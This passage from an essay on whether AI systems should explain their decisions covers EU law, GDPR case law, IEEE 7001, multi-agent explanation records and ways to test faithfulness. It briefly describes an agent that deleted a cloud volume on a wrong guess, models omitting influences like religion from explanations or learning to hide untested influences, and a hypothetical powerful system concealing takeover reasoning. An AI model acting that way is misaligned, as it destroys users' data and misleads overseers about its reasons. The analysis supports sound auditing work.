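The PocketOS confession contains several ideas worth testing. An engineer could rebuild the situation with an imitation of Railway that records a request to delete a volume but doesn't carry it out. Starting just before the deletion, the engineer could run the agent 100 times in each of these conditions:

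- with nothing changed;
- with Railway's documentation on volumes added to its context;
- with a rule against deleting cloud storage, since the rule it quoted covered only git commands;
- with the credential problem solved.

Suppose the agent requests the deletion in 60 of the unchanged runs. If the documentation reduces this to 5, that strongly supports the agent's statement that it acted on a wrong guess. If the agent still requests the deletion 58 times, the guess wasn't the main cause, and requiring agents to read the documentation would be a poor remedy.

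Training a model to confess might make its list of actions more complete, but investigators would still need such tests to establish why it acted. Karvonen and colleagues found that other models can often guess the cause of a strange behaviour from a description. A second model, or a colleague, might think of the missing confirmation step or the powerful key, which the agent's confession doesn't mention.

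What an agent writes while working may help explain a failure more than what it writes afterwards. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning from the household tasks, the judges' accuracy at finding the faulty step fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. Planted errors like these may, however, show up more plainly in an agent's reasoning than natural ones do. In the PocketOS case, a note about the volume's scope written before the deletion would be better evidence than the apology that the agent had guessed, because the agent could not have written the note to suit Crane's question.

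An investigator can ask each agent in a system what it received and what it relied on. If the research agent reports that it couldn't open the delivery record and the analyst agent reports that deliveries were on time, the notes passed between them are the obvious place to intervene. The investigator could add a line to the notes about the unopened record, rerun the analyst agent several times and count how often it still keeps the supplier.

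## Should AI systems be required to explain themselves?

A company whose AI agents reject a supplier can rerun them to find out why. The supplier can't do this, and neither can someone whose loan application an AI system has turned down. Both have to rely on what the company using the system tells them, so some people want the law to require explanations.

A law could require that someone explain an AI system's decision, that the system write the explanation itself, or that the explanation be faithful. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. An employee reruns the model with different incomes and tells the applicant that the model would have approved the loan if she had earned €300 more a month. This explanation is faithful, but the system didn't write it. If the bank instead forwards the model's own statement that her debts were too high, she gets a self-explanation that may be unfaithful.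 A letter that cites "our lending criteria" is an explanation of a sort, but the system didn't write it and it doesn't give the cause of the refusal. An argument for one of these requirements may not support the others.

### What existing rules demand

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and education, except those listed under critical infrastructure. The organisation that uses the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (European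 Commission, *Article 86*). An employee can write this explanation, because the article doesn't require the system to produce it. The article also sets no test of whether the explanation names the real causes.

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't postpone Article 86 itself. But the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained, while the delay was still a proposal, that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. On that reading, nobody can rely on the right before December 2027.

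The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to learn how a significant decision about them was made when software alone made it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency refused to tell her how the assessment worked. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company in this position must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied".

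SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* says that handing over an algorithm would not be enough, but that telling the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result could be appropriate. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the agency must explain any difference between its actual result and the one it reported to her.

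The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation, and the Court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual that the company can test by running the software again. But the duty falls on the company, which would risk breaking the rule if it just forwarded a language model's account of its own decision, because that account may not describe what the model did.

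IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard for autonomous systems, comes closest to requiring systems to explain themselves. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard treats transparency as something engineers can measure and test. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires little more than a manual with examples. At level 3, users can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4, they can ask for one of what it would do in a given situation. Whoever specifies the system chooses the level, so the standard doesn't make self-explanation compulsory. None of these rules therefore requires every system it covers to explain itself.

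### The case for a requirement

People need explanations to contest decisions. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without them consumers can't detect errors or discrimination, or challenge an unfair result. Suppose a bank rejects an application because its records wrongly show an unpaid debt. If the bank tells the applicant this, she can have the record corrected. If it cites her income instead, she will send payslips and be refused again. She needs a faithful explanation, whoever writes it. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request and, if they think they owe no explanation, to promptly say why.

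An operator who wants to correct a fault also needs to know its real cause, and has more ways to find it. An agent's confession can suggest what to test, as in the PocketOS case. But requiring logs and restorable copies of each run would help the operator more than requiring the agent to confess.

The need for self-explanation is strongest between agents working together. When the research agent's login expires, it may be the only part of the system with that information, and the analyst agent needs it immediately. A rule that agents must report whatever blocked their work would be narrow, and an engineer could check compliance against the trace. The rule would go further than Agent2Agent, which leaves such reasons optional, but it wouldn't settle questions about motives, such as whether a buying agent refused an offer because of its budget.

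A stated reason can also commit a system to a rule that others can check. If the analyst agent rejects a supplier because 14 of its 60 deliveries came late, it should also reject a similar supplier with 20 late deliveries out of 60. The company can hold the agent to this rule even if late deliveries didn't cause the original rejection. Self-explanation can therefore be useful even when it doesn't correctly report what caused a past decision, but this depends on somebody enforcing the commitment. Without enforcement, a model may break its own stated principle, as GPT-5.2 did in the dilemma about the self-driving car.

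Another argument is that a requirement would influence which AI systems developers build. It would probably be hardest to meet for systems that work with concepts people don't share, which may also be the hardest to keep to human purposes. The requirement might then slow risky designs more than safe ones, making it a milder alternative to a general pause in AI development. The explanations would come from experiments that change the conditions and record when the system's answer changes, and separate, well-tested AI systems would help with this work. Because nobody would have to trust the system's own account, the argument supports requiring faithful explanations but not self-explanations.

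Such experiments would be hardest on powerful systems, where the law would matter most. Suppose a regulator asks one why it said it doesn't plan to take control from people. Its answer may have depended on its estimate of whether it would succeed, and not on anything in the question. Testers would have to find that estimate in the system's internal activity and change it, but a system made to expect success might try to take control. The law would also be difficult to write, because a broad version could block useful software and a narrow one would leave gaps that developers could use.

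Li makes the most direct case for having the model explain itself. The technology behind ChatGPT had existed for years before a simple chat window brought it to the public, and Li thinks interpretability could spread the same way. A user could question the model about its workings, ask for more or less detail, and correct it in one conversation. Li worries that a separate tool might contradict the chatbot and undermine trust in it. But if the two disagree, the user has good reason to trust the chatbot less, and a user who heard only from the chatbot would not see the problem.

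If a model also met Li's causality requirement, a user could tell it to stop using gender in its decisions and expect its behaviour to change. Changing a model's behaviour to match its explanations might also lead it to rely on methods that it can describe in words. Li lists several unsolved problems, including how to produce enough accurate training examples and whether learning to explain would damage a model's other abilities. This is a good argument for research on self-explanation, but a legal duty to explain would depend on results that the research has not yet produced.

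### Objections and replies

Requiring AI systems to explain themselves could falsely reassure people. Even in Mayne and colleagues' tests, where explanations helped on average, some explanations left all five predictors wrong. A person who receives such an explanation in an official letter may see no reason to look further. The best reply to this objection is that people already receive unreliable explanations, because chatbots answer "why?" whether or not a law requires it. A law could improve this by requiring companies to test their systems' explanations and publish how often they fail. This reply only supports a law that requires explanations to be faithful, because a law that required only self-explanation would lend authority to statements nobody had checked.

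Companies would also have an incentive to train models to give reasons that customers and officials accept. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely mentioned the influence of an applicant's religion. Rewarding a model for explanations that reviewers like could make such omissions more common. Developers can avoid this by rewarding explanations that match experimental results, as Cheah and colleagues did. However, models that learned to report one kind of influence rarely learned to report another. A model could therefore learn to disclose only the influences that auditors usually test for. Auditors would have to vary their tests and keep some of them secret.

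Testing explanations costs money. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations cost about $1.90 each, excluding the cost of running the model under study. At that price, a bank would pay $1.9 million to investigate a million decisions. For $1,900, it could instead investigate a random sample of 1,000 and estimate the share of inaccurate explanations to within about 3 percentage points, assuming each investigation was correct. Investigations this cheap detect only large effects, so the bank would have to spend more on a decision that a customer contested.

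Companies object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet made this argument, and the Court of Justice answered that a company can submit the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The kind of explanation the Court suggested also reveals little. An applicant who learns that another €300 a month would have secured the loan can't reconstruct the bank's model. Someone who collected thousands of such explanations might be able to copy the model or learn to manipulate it. That risk justifies limiting how many explanations one person can request, but not refusing one to an applicant who has been turned down.

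The most serious objection to requiring explanations is that tested reliability matters more. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieved pain, because experience had shown that it worked. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces might likewise be worth using even if nobody can explain its decisions. A well-tested system that offered no explanations would be a better choice than an untested one that explained itself fluently.

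Reliability is an average over many decisions, so it is little use to a person contesting one of them. A loan model that is right 99% of the time can still refuse an applicant because of a false entry in her file, and knowing the model's accuracy doesn't help her find that entry. Reliability tests also cover only the conditions that the testers chose. An organisation should therefore be allowed to use a system only if it passes reliability tests, and people should then get explanations that help them challenge its decisions.

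### People also misreport their reasons

It may seem unfair to demand more from machines than from people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. In one experiment, passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

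As with hint tests on language models, this shows an influence on the group, not on each person. Some people would have picked the same pair wherever it was placed, so not every denial was wrong. But the position clearly affected many choices, and nobody reported it.

Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own judgements with outsiders' guesses. In one study, students assessed a job applicant from a file in which the researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. The students' reports of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of others who had never seen the file. Neither group's answers matched the measured effects, except for the judgement of her intelligence, where both groups were fairly accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves largely by applying shared ideas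 about what usually causes what. Similarly, neither of the two models that Karvonen and colleagues compared predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

The psychological evidence is a reason to check both human and machine explanations, not to lower the standard for machines to how well people explain themselves. Where a lot is at stake, institutions don't simply accept people's accounts of their own motives. If a rejected applicant accuses an employer of discrimination, a tribunal can examine the records and how the employer treated similar applicants, even if the manager sincerely denies discriminating.

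Machines are also easier to check than people. A company can have a model assess the same applicant 100 times with no memory of the earlier assessments, which is impossible with a human manager. The company also has more reason to check a model, because one model may decide millions of cases, and the same factor may influence all of them without appearing in its explanations. But it is easier to hold people to the reasons they give. A manager can remember giving a reason and may face consequences for not following it later. A model may start its next conversation with no record of the reason it gave, so the company has to keep that record and make sure the model follows it.

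### When several agents contributed

Neither EU right would help the rejected supplier, because Annex III doesn't list the choice of suppliers and the GDPR protects people, not companies. Suppose instead that the two agents screen job applicants. The research agent writes notes on each candidate, and the company rejects those the analyst agent advises against. Annex III lists employment, so from December 2027 a rejected candidate could ask the company for an explanation. The European Commission has confirmed that the AI Act applies to AI agents, even though it doesn't treat them as a separate category. The company would have to provide the explanation, however many agents had contributed, and couldn't refer the candidate to one of them.

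If the research agent belongs to another business, responsibility is less clear. In the Austrian case, the phone company refused the contract, but the customer sought her explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, which had calculated the assessment. Article 86 places the duty on the organisation that uses the system to make the decision. That organisation may not be able to explain much if the outside agent returns only its conclusions, as Agent2Agent permits. Before it lets such an agent influence decisions about people, it should secure a contractual right to see the agent's logs and have the agent rerun. Raza and colleagues list coordination between agents as a gap in current regulations.

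Even with every agent's explanation, the company might not be able to explain the result. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. Explanations of different components come in forms that nobody can compare directly, such as a map of important pixels and a log of actions. An error can also take several steps to have a visible effect. A system might misread its surroundings, reason from that mistake, choose the wrong tool, and fail seven steps after the misreading. Each step might have a sensible explanation given what came before. And if the system serves many users at once, investigators may struggle to tell which records belong to the failure.

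Zhu and colleagues also warn that people may be blamed for actions they had no real chance to review. An employee who approves hundreds of the analyst agent's recommendations a day is in this position. Putting the employee's name on the explanation would satisfy a demand that somebody answer for the decision, but the employee would know no more than the candidate about what caused it.

Their remedy is to explain the whole system's behaviour by tracing causes across steps and agents. They would judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, not by how accurately it represents a model's internals. That is a sensible way to choose tools for engineers, but it isn't enough for a rejected candidate, who needs to know what counted against her even if the answer wouldn't help anyone prevent the next failure.

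Zhu and colleagues doubt that Shapley values can divide responsibility between components. The usual calculation needs a result for every combination of components, but most combinations don't work. For example, a planning component can do nothing useful without the perception component that supplies its input. Causal Agent Replay avoids this problem by redoing steps instead of removing them. It can therefore estimate the agents' shares of responsibility, but only if the company has kept enough information to restart the run.

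### A record for the supplier decision

Raza and colleagues propose that a system assemble a standard six-part record, the Minimal Explanation Packet, for each decision. For the supplier decision, the two agents' packets might contain the following invented details.

| Part of the packet | Research agent | Analyst agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, with rejected alternatives | Get prices and the delivery record, then write notes; decided against contacting other customers | Compare the notes with the company's criteria; decided against asking for more evidence |
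| References to evidence | Identifier and hash of the delivery record | Identifier and hash of the research agent's notes |
| Tool calls, results and errors | One request, which returned 60 deliveries, 14 of them late | None |
| Rules triggered and differences between groups | None | Rejection rate 2 points higher for small suppliers than for large ones |
| Signatures and times | Signed at 10:02 | Signed at 10:05 |
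| Energy and computing used | 4 steps | 1 step |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If the hash in the analyst agent's packet matches the notes the research agent signed, nobody changed the notes in between. Raza and colleagues suggest linking agents' packets in this way to reconstruct how the group reached its result. The manager could trace the remark that the supplier seemed a poor choice back to the research agent, and see that the delivery record contained no such opinion.

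Before releasing a decision, the system would run four checks on the packet:

- the signatures are valid;
- the hashes match the recorded run;
- the agent's actions agree with its plan to at least a chosen degree, τ;
- the difference in results between groups is no more than a chosen limit, ε.

If any check fails, the system withholds the decision, alerts a person and undoes what it has done. Raza and colleagues propose the packet but leave testing it to future work.

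The supplier's rejection could pass all four checks even if its explanation were misleading. The signatures and hashes would show that the notes were authentic, and the analyst agent would have followed its plan by reading them and deciding. But the notes contain both the late deliveries and the remark, and the packet doesn't show which one led to the rejection. Like an ordinary trace, the packet records what happened, so it would meet a requirement for documentation but not one for a faithful explanation.

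It would be more useful if it also included the analyst agent's own explanation, labeled as a self-explanation and timestamped so that readers can tell whether the agent wrote it before or after the decision. It should also include the results of any experiments, such as the manager's reruns without the remark and without the delivery record. The manager could then tell the supplier that the remark had mattered far more than the late deliveries, and the supplier could ask what the remark was based on.

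The company wouldn't have to run these experiments for every decision. It could wait until a supplier objected, if it could still use the same version of the model with the same settings and had kept the notes exactly as the analyst agent received them. The hash alone would not be enough, because the company could use it to confirm that a copy of the notes is genuine but not to recover deleted notes.
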